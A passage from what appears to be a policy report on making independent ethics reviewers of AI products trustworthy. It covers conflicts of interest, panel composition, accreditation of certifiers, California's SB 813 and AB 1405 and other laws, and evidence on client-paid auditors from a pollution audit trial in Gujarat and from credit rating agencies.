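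AEF-1's checklist covers people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not those who used to. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not list the earlier job. Scientific journals usually cover a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

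A future job can influence a reviewer more than a past one. Bak-Coleman, citing METR's disclosures, reports that one evaluator in the October assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. The checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, which was accurate but not very informative. Reviewers should have to report any serious job approach from a developer and leave the case while the talks last. A waiting period after the review, like the one discussed for embedded evaluators, would cover later offers.

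Reviewers who have consulted for an AI company may also end up judging their own advice. One researcher consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its safety document for GPT-4o, then co-authored an outside evaluation of the same model. A four-year limit like the one for journal authors would cover most such cases. Kalkar and colleagues would also stop review bodies from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, much as US law restricts what financial auditors can sell to their clients.

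Personal relationships are harder to define. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic under the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. That seems plausible, but a large accounting firm can usually avoid withdrawing by assigning someone without such ties.

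Recusal doesn't help with shared funders, because everyone at a review body has the same ones. Bak-Coleman argues that many AI evaluators depend on donors from effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with its money and prioritizes AI risk. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose those donors' stakes in AI companies. A review body can at least publish its donors' names and known holdings so readers can judge for themselves.

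Ideological commitments are the hardest conflict to regulate. Almost anyone who knows enough to review a school tutor will have opinions about technology in classrooms. Kalkar and colleagues accept that reviewers have values, but expect those values not to settle the result in advance. They also acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to measure such conflicts. A practical test is to ask each reviewer, before the review starts, what evidence would change their mind. A teacher who would reject any tutor, or a researcher who would approve any tutor that raises test scores, can still advise but shouldn't vote. In its letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the AI Evaluator Forum (2026) asks AI companies to use several evaluation organisations with differing viewpoints and to let them say where they disagree. A review body could similarly publish dissenting opinions.

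#### What strict rules do to a small pool

Each of these rules is reasonable, but together they can exclude most of the available experts. Suppose 100 people are qualified to test a large developer's model, and each person is counted only under the first rule that excludes them.

| Rule | People excluded | People left |
|---|---|---|
| They or close family own shares in the developer or a competitor | 15 | 85 |
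| They worked for one of these companies in the past four years | 30 | 55 |
| They consulted for one in the past four years | 10 | 45 |
| They are discussing a job with one | 5 | 40 |
| They have a partner or close friend at the developer | 15 | 25 |

If one in five of the remaining 25 is free when the review starts, the body has five people to choose from, and they may include some of the least experienced.

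Members of the panels that write US heart treatment guidelines can discuss a drug despite a relevant tie to its maker or a competitor, but they can't vote on the affected recommendations. A review body could adopt a similar compromise, letting a recent employee of the developer explain how the system works but not vote. The voters may defer to this person, as they may to outside consultants, so the body should have at least one voting member with no conflict who knows enough to challenge the explanation.

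The maths tutor is an easier case. Few reviewers will have ties to a company with 20 employees, though many may have worked for the large developer that supplies its model. That developer gains little from the approval of one tutor, so it would normally be enough for reviewers to declare that they worked there. If the main question is whether the model itself is at fault, the developer's former employees shouldn't vote.

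### Appointment, terms and dismissal

Google's external council collapsed partly because of whom the company appointed. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a separate committee choose a board's first members, since it can give the task more time, and that the board then choose their successors. This keeps outsiders from changing the board's direction over time. But members may choose successors who think as they do. An open call for candidates and a selection panel on which current members are a minority would reduce that risk.

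Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms that the board can renew twice. A member who hopes for renewal has some reason to please whoever decides. A single term of five or six years would give members more independence, but it would use up scarce experts faster. A body could apply the single-term rule only to voting members and let former members return as advisers.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that a board be able to remove a member only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking its code of conduct, and never because of a decision the member made. Members of Meta's Oversight Board have further protection because a trust, rather than Meta, holds their contracts, and a separate group of trustees must agree before the trust ends a contract.

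In a commercial review body, the body's own managers may threaten members' independence. If a panel refuses to approve the tutor and the company takes its next three products to another reviewer, a manager could quietly stop assigning cases to the members who voted against it. Protection from dismissal would not prevent this, so the body should assign cases by rota or by lot among members with the right expertise. Full-time staff who write an unwelcome report need the same protection from dismissal as voting members.

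### Lay members and pupils

A review body can easily appoint lay members and then ignore them. Adan and colleagues distinguish between contributing material to an evaluation and setting its rules, such as what counts as harm. A parent who suggests a few awkward questions to ask the tutor has only contributed material. Lay members should therefore help write the list of questions the review must answer, at the start, when they can still add one about whether children feel watched. They should also vote on the result.

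The body should recruit parents through an open call in several schools. Parents proposed by the company, or by a head teacher who has already bought the tutor, may be unusually keen on it. Two parents can't represent every family, but the body can choose people with different experience, such as one whose child finds maths hard and one whose family speaks another language at home. Having two lay members also makes it easier for each to speak up in a room full of specialists.

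Parents need practical help to take part. The body should pay them the same meeting fee as the other members, cover childcare and meet when they aren't at work. Staff can write a plain summary of the application, let the parents try the tutor before the meeting and answer their questions. The chair could invite them to speak before the experts do, since a parent may drop a good objection after three specialists have called the product safe. Over time, lay members start to think like the specialists around them, which is another reason for fixed terms.

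Pupils of 11 to 14 shouldn't have to vote on a company's product, but they know things their parents don't. With the families' consent, staff could watch small groups use the tutor and ask them what they would never type into it. Someone who left school recently could take one of the lay seats and present the pupils' answers to the panel. If the panel approves the tutor despite the pupils' objections, it should explain to them how it dealt with those objections.

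## Accrediting and supervising review bodies

A school that receives a favourable review of the maths tutor can't easily find out whether the reviewers were competent and independent. An accreditor can check this once on behalf of every school. In AI, the closest working example is the accreditation of certifiers, firms that check whether an organisation's AI management system (the policies and processes it uses to control how it develops or uses AI) meets an international standard.

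### From application to surveillance

Accreditors in different countries follow much the same steps. ANAB, the largest accreditor in North America, describes them for certifiers of management systems, and JASANZ's *Exploring Accreditation Standards* gives a similar account for Australia and New Zealand:

1. The certifier applies for a defined scope. It shows that it is a legal entity with a suitable structure, pays a fee and names each standard it wants to certify against.
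2. The accreditor checks the certifier's documents, which the certifier can correct and resubmit.
3. Assessors visit the certifier's office and watch its auditors carry out a real audit.
4. The accreditor decides whether to grant accreditation, and for which standards.
5. The accreditor keeps checking. ANAB repeats the office visit and the observed audit every year, and fully reassesses the certifier at the end of a five-year cycle.
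6. If the certifier no longer meets the requirements, the accreditor can suspend or withdraw the accreditation, or narrow its scope.

An accreditor's document check can cover every clause of the relevant standards. India's accreditor, NABCB, uses a form called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). For each clause, the certifier names the document that meets it, and the assessors answer yes or no and add comments.

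A certifier could pass that check with excellent procedures that its staff ignore, so watching the staff work matters more. If the certifier reviews school software, the assessors would sit in on a panel meeting about a real product. They could see whether the parents on the panel get a chance to speak, or whether the chair has decided the result beforehand. But the panel may behave better than usual in front of assessors, and one meeting a year is a small sample.

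#### How often certifiers lose accreditation

ANAB's record of withdrawals has 78 entries from January 2020 to July 2026. In 72 of them the stated reason is "voluntary", including ten that followed an acquisition. Only one entry mentions a failure to meet requirements, and that certifier, Graybie, also had financial problems. ANAB had suspended Graybie six months earlier, according to its list of suspensions.

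This record could mean that certifiers rarely fall far short of the requirements, or that accreditors usually get them to correct their faults. But a certifier that expects to lose its accreditation can give it up first, and the withdrawal would be recorded as voluntary. Customers would learn more from a public list of withdrawals if it stated whether the accreditor had open complaints or unresolved findings when the certifier left.

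Accreditors sometimes act against important institutions. On 11 July 2023, the Irish accreditor suspended the country's national standards body for certain kinds of certification after finding several failures in a June audit, according to Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2023). The standards body could continue some of its audits, but only under conditions.

### The standards at each level

Each level of the system has its own standard:

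| Organisation or system | Standard it has to meet |
|---|---|
| Accreditor | ISO/IEC 17011 |
| Certifier of any management system | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| Certifier of AI management systems | ISO/IEC 42006, in addition to ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| The developer's AI management system | ISO/IEC 42001 |

The Global Wind Organisation notes that ISO/IEC 17011 requires procedures for suspending or withdrawing accreditation and for reducing its scope. Accreditors also belong to international bodies that recognise their work. For example, IAAC's *ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB)* lists the standards for which this association of accreditors in the Americas recognises ANAB. Without such recognition, a certifier could set up a friendly accreditor and obtain its approval.

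#### ISO/IEC 42006

ISO/IEC (2025) published the standard for certifiers of AI management systems in July 2025. It requires each auditor to have university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of experience related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of specialised training and recent experience of auditing other management systems. As a team, they must understand bias, risk assessment, the client's technology and the laws on AI, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

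The people who review audit reports and handle appeals need similar knowledge. Otherwise an auditor's technical mistake could go unnoticed, or a client could win an appeal by confusing the people who hear it.

Certifiers can't advise their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name. A certifier may still point out a weakness during an audit, as long as it doesn't recommend a specific solution. These limits are stricter than China's 2026 rules, which apparently let a service centre help with a risk assessment and then review the project.

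Under the standard, the certifier also asks before the audit whether the client wants to withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the audit would be inadequate without that material, the certifier must tell the client that the audit can't go ahead until they agree on access. An ethics review body could easily adopt this rule, which would save both sides from spending weeks on a review that ends in "insufficient evidence".

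But the standard does not require an ethicist, a lay member or anyone who speaks for the people a system affects. The auditors must know the client's business sector, which for the maths tutor would be education, but none of them has to be a teacher. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise product labelling. The tutor's developer could be certified for well-run procedures and still sell a tutor that discourages weaker pupils.

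#### Who has accreditation

At least eight certifiers are accredited to certify AI management systems. Schellman (2024) was the first accredited by ANAB. UKAS, the UK's national accreditor, accredited BSI first, after a pilot, and BSI (2026) now also has accreditation from ANAB and the Dutch accreditor. ANAB has also accredited DQS (2026), Perry Johnson Registrars and, in August 2026, ControlCase. UKAS has also accredited LRQA and, as Manufacturing Chemist (2026) reported, ISOQAR. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) lists Italy's Accredia as the company's accreditor.

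Some of the eight may not have had to meet ISO/IEC 42006 when first accredited. Schellman was accredited in September 2024, before the standard existed, and UKAS's announcement about BSI mentions only the general standard for certifiers. Both ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* and UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* now list ISO/IEC 42006 among the relevant standards, so later assessments presumably have covered it or will.

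All of these accreditations are for certifying management systems. A developer seeking an ethics review could reasonably treat such an accreditation as evidence of good record-keeping and technical knowledge, but not of skill in deciding whether a product should exist.

### California's independent verification organisations

Under California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, a state agency will recognise reviewers itself. According to the enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs), application requirements, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The law sets no date for the first designation, although Kalkar and colleagues describe 2028 as the deadline for would-be IVOs to obtain one.

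Applicants will have to submit evidence of their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and documents that let the agency verify their claims. When it writes the criteria, the agency must at least consider whether an IVO:

- can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and choose suitable measures for doing so
- has staff with enough technical expertise
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest, including financial ones
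- does not depend on the company under assessment for its operations or management, and is free of that company's control when it reaches conclusions.

An IVO may take a fee from the company it assesses if the fee doesn't depend on the result. The criteria therefore leave some difficult cases open. Accenture, for example, has a joint business group with Anthropic and sells services based on its models, though Anthropic doesn't control it. The agency will have to decide whether disclosure and internal separation are enough, or whether the firm can't assess Anthropic at all.

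The procedures for suspension must cover failures to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The law does not require the agency to inspect finished assessments, so unless the agency adds inspections, it will probably learn of bad work mainly from complaints. The law also does not specify what happens to an IVO's earlier reports when it loses its designation. A school that relied on such a report would need to know whether to have the tutor reviewed again.

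Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation. It must summarise its standards and methods, and describe changes to its application details and any changes in governance or funding that affect its independence. It can redact trade secrets and security information but must explain the redactions and keep the original for five years. It doesn't have to report how many systems it assessed or how many failed, so legislators might not learn from the reports whether it has ever found a serious fault.

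SB 813 does not require any developer to use an IVO. MLex (2026) describes this law and California's companion law on auditors as a first step towards future audit requirements. That may be right, but for now demand for IVOs depends on customers, insurers and developers who want outside proof that a developer has taken care.

It is unclear whether an ethics review body could become an IVO. The law defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. Under another clause, an IVO does not have to audit compliance with state law to register. An ethics panel that asks whether a school should use a tutor at all might rely on that clause, but it would be safer to offer some audits too.

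#### What a review counts for in court

An early draft of SB 813 would have given reviews much more legal weight. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private certifying organisations for renewable three-year periods. If somebody sued a developer for personal injury or property damage, and one of these organisations had certified the product at the time of the injury, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, though the plaintiff could have tried to rebut this.

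Suppose a companion app encourages a user to stop taking medication and the user becomes seriously ill. Under the draft, a certified developer would have started the case with an advantage, and the user would have needed evidence of carelessness, much of it probably in the developer's files. Under the enacted law, the developer's audit under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. The developer can present it as a sign of care, and the user can argue that it never tested conversations about medication.

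The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to pay for certification, but also a reason to find the most lenient certifier. A mistake by that certifier could have left an injured user without compensation. The final rule creates less demand for reviews but gives developers a better reason to choose a thorough one, because the other side can attack gaps in the review.

### California's registry of AI auditors

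The companion law, AB 1405, requires the same agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law. A review of whether a maths tutor should rate children's motivation would usually fall outside this definition, so an ethics panel could do it without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes the final text of the law, which differs from earlier versions.

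To register, an auditor provides its contact details, any certifications or accreditations, a list of the laws it audits against and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It also submits its standard procedure and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The law doesn't set an entrance test or require the agency to verify what auditors submit, so a fictitious auditor might get a registration number as easily as GAO's fictitious medical review board did. Every registered auditor must display its number in its advertising. The agency has to state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but a customer who sees only the advertisement may miss this.

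The rules on how registered auditors work are much stronger than the rules on who can register. Auditors must follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, and each audit team must have the necessary skills. Each report must describe what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in evidence or access. Auditors must keep their records for ten years and can't audit systems they helped to design or run.

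The final text is weaker on job offers than earlier versions, which barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. It bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could start talks as soon as their work on it ends. Anyone who had an important role in the audited work at the company must still wait 12 months before auditing it.

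Licensed accountants and their firms can follow their own professional rules instead of the law's independence requirements, and their own reporting standards if the report covers the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the state's accountancy board. This arrangement spares firms from following two sets of rules, and accountants' independence rules are well developed. However, an accountancy board may know little about testing a language model.

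Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors can't punish employees who do so. The agency can investigate but doesn't have to. It can remove an auditor after giving notice and a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. An auditor who is removed can no longer legally do the work, whereas an IVO that loses its designation under SB 813 can apparently continue to assess AI systems without the title.

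### Other ways to recognise reviewers

Kalkar and colleagues list the other US laws and proposals as of October 2026. Connecticut's law of May 2026 creates a pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Developers take part voluntarily, and those that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which is a clearer legal reward than California offers.

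Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028, but it does not name an authority to approve the auditors. Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developer. A developer could choose an auditor in good faith and learn only in a dispute that the state does not consider the auditor competent. Accreditation or a Californian designation could become useful evidence of competence, even though Illinois requires neither.

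An Ohio bill would let the state's Attorney General license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and revoke the licence of any whose methods become obsolete. That ground for revocation is worth copying, because an honest and careful reviewer can still use tests that newer models pass easily.

Two federal proposals from mid-2026 relied on licensed IVOs. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license them to audit frontier models twice a year. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce. Congress had passed neither by early December, when Transformer reported that a revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and that a rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would place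 government evaluators inside AI companies.

The June draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. ISO/IEC 42006 instead requires certifiers to have insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. Immunity would make it easier for small organisations to assess very large companies, but it would also remove one reason to be careful. An insurance requirement preserves that reason, but there is a risk that only large firms could afford the cover needed to take on the largest clients.

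In the European Union, national authorities designate notified bodies under the AI Act and can suspend or withdraw the designation. Some developers of high-risk systems, including many makers of AI for medical devices, must use a notified body. The UK relies on voluntary accreditation through UKAS. The government's 2025 roadmap for AI assurance put more emphasis on building a profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics.

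| Route | Who recognises the reviewer | Test | Is review compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International standards | A national accreditor, such as ANAB or UKAS | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 | No |
| California, SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Criteria on expertise, methods and independence, due by 2028 | No |
| California, AB 1405 | The same agency, by registration | Required information, with no test of competence | No, but auditors must register from 2029 |
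| Connecticut | Department of Consumer Protection | Selection for a pilot of up to five IVOs | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Nobody named | "Competent" and "financially independent" | Yes, yearly from 2028 for large frontier developers |
| Ohio (bill) | Attorney General | Independence and rigorous methods | No |
| FRONTIER Act (as introduced) | Department of Commerce | Federal licence | Yes, twice a year for very large developers |
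| EU AI Act | National authorities | Legal requirements on competence and independence | For some high-risk systems |
| China's 2026 rules | Provincial and central authorities, which set up service centres | Written procedures and capable full-time staff | Yes, for projects that pose ethical risks |

Illinois and China most clearly require review, but their criteria for reviewers are among the vaguest. This is a problem because developers who must buy a review they don't value will look for a lenient one.

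### Designation by field of work

Kalkar and her co-authors propose a stricter system, in which each IVO is designated only for defined kinds of work. An IVO designated to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms would have no authority to assess a company's cyber capabilities. Its findings would also apply only to a particular version and use of a system. If the maths tutor's developer switched to a new language model, it could not keep advertising the old result.

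A separate body would grant designations and supervise IVOs. It would not do evaluations itself, because it would then compete with the organisations it supervises and might have to judge its own work. It could be a government agency or a private non-profit like ABET, which accredits engineering degrees in the US. The paper suggests that independence from government might protect the body from political changes and public-sector limits on pay. But a private body would need some public accountability, because its decisions could put a reviewer out of business.

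At first, the accrediting body would check what it can already verify, mainly technical expertise, knowledge of the field and quality management. Small IVOs could meet the quality management requirement with clear written procedures instead of a compliance department. As researchers validate better testing methods, the accrediting body would also require IVOs to use them.

The most useful part of the proposal is the inspection of finished work. The supervisor would examine a random sample of evaluations, plus those with the most serious consequences and those that drew credible complaints. It would accept each one, accept it with corrections or declare it materially deficient. An IVO would have to repeat unsupported analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it could not take new work while the supervisor reconsidered its designation.

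Random checks alone are not enough. Suppose an IVO completes 40 evaluations a year, four of which have a serious fault that any inspector would recognise. A supervisor that checks five at random has a 43% chance of finding at least one of the four. The chance rises to 70% with ten checks and 95% with 20. Checking half of all evaluations would be very expensive, so the supervisor also needs complaints and information about consequences to identify the evaluations most likely to have problems. It still needs some random checks, because an IVO could otherwise do careful work only for famous clients.

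### The main objections

One objection is that nobody can accredit AI reviewers properly until there are agreed standards for their work. Citizen Portal reported that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce, speaking at a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, called the bill "premature" for this reason and warned that a registry without clear standards would breed distrust. A supporter from the Transparency Coalition compared registered AI auditors to financial auditors, on whom businesses already rely. The comparison is rather generous, because financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to check against.

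Kalkar and colleagues agree that the standards and institutions are immature, and propose adding requirements in stages, which partly answers the objection. An accreditor can already check whether a reviewer owns shares in the developer, has ever tested a language model or keeps adequate records, and it would be a mistake to put off these checks until there is a perfect benchmark. Schellman's accreditation shows that an accreditor can begin with a general standard and add a specialised one later.

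Customers may not notice how little an early designation covers. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have had a state commission write its own standards for assessing AI systems. According to the California Assembly, these would have included minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced ones for safety. The enacted law mainly directs the agency to draw on existing standards, some of which don't suit newer systems. A designation should therefore list the questions for which the reviewer has no reliable method.

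The second objection is that accreditation rewards procedures instead of judgement. The record in medicine supports this, since officials knew of no evidence that AAHRPP accreditation improves ethics boards. Observed audits and spot checks would help because they bring assessors closer to actual decisions, but they don't prove that the reviewer protects anyone. A supervisor could test this by giving newly accredited reviewers and comparable applicants the same mock project before and after accreditation, and publishing how many planted faults each group found.

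Accreditation may also protect the first review bodies to be accredited. UKAS began with seven certifiers and invited participants in its pilot to help work out how accreditation would apply to AI. An accreditor needs practical advice from people who do the work, but they may recommend requirements that suit their own firms. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a team leader needs supervised experience with an auditor who has already completed at least three audits of AI management systems. Newcomers may have to get that experience through a competitor. Until the end of 2027, information security audits can count instead, which makes entry easier for established security certifiers but not for a group of ethicists and teachers.

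Mergers can add to the problem. Since March 2025, ANAB has recorded eight withdrawals of a certifier's full accreditation after an acquisition. These firms mostly certify things other than AI, but the pattern resembles what happened to independent medical boards. Connecticut's limit of five IVOs could have a similar effect if the state keeps it after the pilot, because a sixth organisation would have to wait for a place even if it were better than the other five.

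Some of the barriers come from requirements that protect quality, so it would be unwise to drop all of those requirements. Kalkar et al. would let small organisations form consortia and would scale the paperwork to an organisation's size. An accreditor could also offer a provisional status, in which a new body takes on low-risk projects and an experienced assessor checks every review. This would cost the accreditor more per review than an annual visit, but it would let a good new body build a record.

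### What an accreditor could check in an ethics review

Suppose a panel votes four to three to approve the maths tutor, including its weekly ratings of pupils' motivation. An accreditor can find out a good deal about how the panel reached this decision, even though it can't look up whether the decision was right.

| Part of the review | A fault the accreditor could find |
|---|---|
| Membership | A voting member had recently advised the developer and didn't declare it |
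| Questions | Nobody asked whether a family could refuse the tutor |
| Facts | The panel believed that teachers couldn't read pupils' conversations, but they can |
| Evidence | The panel relied on a trial with 17-year-olds, although the tutor is for pupils of 11 to 14 |
| Reasons | The decision doesn't mention the parents' main objection |
| Consistency | The panel refused a similar product last year and didn't explain the difference |
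| Follow-up | Nobody checked whether the developer met the conditions |

The accreditor could find any of these faults without deciding whether software should rate a child's motivation. The factual mistake about the conversations might be serious enough to require a new vote, even if some members would vote the same way again.

Consistency is the hardest of these to judge. If the panel approved one AI tutor and refused another, the products may differ in a way that matters, or the members may have changed their minds for good reasons. A rule that similar cases must always have the same result would preserve old mistakes. Asking the panel to explain the difference is better than treating every change as a fault.

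The accreditor could also give the same file to a second panel. If one panel thinks that parents can opt out and the other thinks they can't, at least one has misread the file. If both agree on the facts but disagree on whether the benefits to most pupils justify discouraging a few, neither has necessarily made a mistake. The accreditor should then check that each panel considered the pupils who would be discouraged, but should not interfere with either panel's decision.

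A panel could write a thoughtful justification for a decision it made to please a client. If a panel often asks small developers for major changes but never asks its largest client for any, the accreditor could examine that client's files closely. This pattern is a more useful sign than the approval rate alone, because a good panel may also approve most products after getting developers to fix them.

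An accreditor can misuse its power by threatening a review body whose conclusions it dislikes. A body that refuses a popular product, or approves an unpopular one, needs the same protection from its accreditor that panel members need from their managers. When an accreditor acts against a body, it should have to name the specific requirement the body broke, and the body should be able to appeal to people who took no part in the decision.

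Ethical judgement also involves predictions, which an accreditor can check later. The panel might approve the tutor because it expects few families to object and the motivation ratings not to change how teachers treat weaker pupils. If it records these predictions before the vote, follow-up staff can compare them with opt-outs, complaints and interviews a year later. One wrong prediction would prove little, but the accreditor can see if a panel repeatedly underestimates harm to pupils, even if nobody agrees on how much harm is acceptable.

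## Paying for independent review

An accredited review body usually gets its income from the companies it reviews. In this client-pays model, the developer chooses its reviewer and can switch to another next time. Kalkar and colleagues report that the leading AI developers and the Trump administration have endorsed this kind of self-regulation in a voluntary accord. Commercial ethics boards in medicine have worked this way for decades, but nobody has measured how being paid by clients affects their decisions. Pollution audits and credit ratings provide better evidence of the model's effects.

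### When leniency pays

Suppose a reviewer finds a serious fault in a client's product. It can refuse approval and risk losing the client, or approve the product and hope that nobody notices the fault. If only money mattered, leniency would pay whenever:

```
chance of losing the client × future fees  >  chance of being caught × penalty
```

Suppose the client pays $100,000 a year and the reviewer hopes to keep the client for four more years, so $400,000 in future fees is at stake. A refusal has a 50% chance of driving the client away. A lenient approval has a 5% chance of being discovered, which would cost the reviewer $1 million in fines and lost business. By approving the product, the reviewer avoids an expected loss of 0.5 × $400,000 = $200,000 in fees but takes on an expected loss of 0.05 × $1 million = $50,000, so it is $150,000 better off on average.

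A higher penalty could reverse this, but it would have to exceed $4 million, which many small reviewers could not pay. Having a third party assign the reviewer is more practical, and makes a reviewer less likely to lose the client by refusing approval. Checking a sample of finished reviews also makes lenient reviewers more likely to be caught.

| Arrangement | Gain from leniency | Expected penalty |
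|---|---|---|
| The client chooses, with few checks | 0.5 × $400,000 = $200,000 | 0.05 × $1 million = $50,000 |
| A third party assigns, with few checks | 0.05 × $400,000 = $20,000 | 0.05 × $1 million = $50,000 |
| The client chooses, with many checks | 0.5 × $400,000 = $200,000 | 0.25 × $1 million = $250,000 |
| A third party assigns, with many checks | 0.05 × $400,000 = $20,000 | 0.25 × $1 million = $250,000 |

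Even with assignment, the table includes a 5% chance of losing the client, because a developer may still get rid of a strict reviewer, for example by alleging a conflict of interest.

These figures are invented, and a different assumption can change the answer. A reviewer that loses a client no longer has to do the work, so it loses only the profit if its staff can start another project at once. With a profit margin of 20%, the gain from leniency in the first row falls to $40,000, which is less than the expected penalty. A reviewer with a waiting list can therefore afford to be strict, but one that depends on a single developer may go out of business if it refuses approval. The inequality also ignores the effect of reputation on other clients. Leniency may attract developers who want an easy approval, while those who need to convince a sceptical customer may prefer a rigorous reviewer.

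### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that the plant hired and paid. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But regulators, auditors and plants all privately agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although the researchers estimated that an honest one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

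Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
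- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched these repeat measurements.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the same colleges repeat some readings at those plants too.

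Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

The new rules made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely. Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both systems at once and reported much more truthfully under the new one, when their pay no longer depended on the plant, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This finding bears on some psychologists' argument that auditors can't stay impartial once they become deeply involved in a client's interests.

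Plants under the new rules also polluted less: six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity. The share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly. Honest reports apparently changed plants' behaviour where a bad report had serious consequences.

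#### Limits of the trial

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checks the readings, auditors can keep a higher fee and still invent the figures. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable despite the checks. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, an assigned auditor has to do it less thoroughly. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but the researchers did not randomise that change.

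The new system did not end false reporting. About 30% of plants submitted no audit in either year, much as before. Two years may be too short for auditors and the people who check them to start colluding. The researchers tentatively estimated a cost of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

The money in the central pool came from the research project, so the trial did not test whether companies would pay into one. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, and introduced them in January 2015. Plants now pay the fee themselves, and J-PAL reports that software assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor the regulator can choose them.

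The biggest limitation in applying the Gujarat findings to ethics review is that an ethical judgement usually has no true value that somebody else can measure, as pollution does. Spot checks will therefore deter leniency less than they did in Gujarat, so it is more important that the developer doesn't choose the reviewer.

### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and the borrower or the bank selling the debt usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top rating, AAA, to many securities backed by risky mortgages. Investors relied on those ratings because the securities were too complicated for most of them to analyse.

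*Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010) summarises the findings of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which examined the two largest credit rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's. From 2002 to 2007, the top three agencies doubled their yearly revenue to more than $6 billion, mostly by rating complex products. By April 2010, the agencies had downgraded to junk 91% of the AAA securities backed by subprime mortgages from 2007, and 93% of those from 2006.

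Internal emails show that analysts were under commercial pressure. One S&P employee complained about having to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". A Merrill Lynch banker accepted a fee on the assumption that Moody's would keep working towards "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". Moody's replied that its analysis was independent of its fees. In early 2007 a UBS banker failed to cooperate with the analysts rating one of the bank's products, and an S&P analyst asked why they had to tolerate this when such deals were unlikely to perform. Both agencies still rated the safest parts of the product AAA, then downgraded them six months later. A reviewer of AI development that fears losing a client may be just as reluctant to insist on seeing missing evidence.

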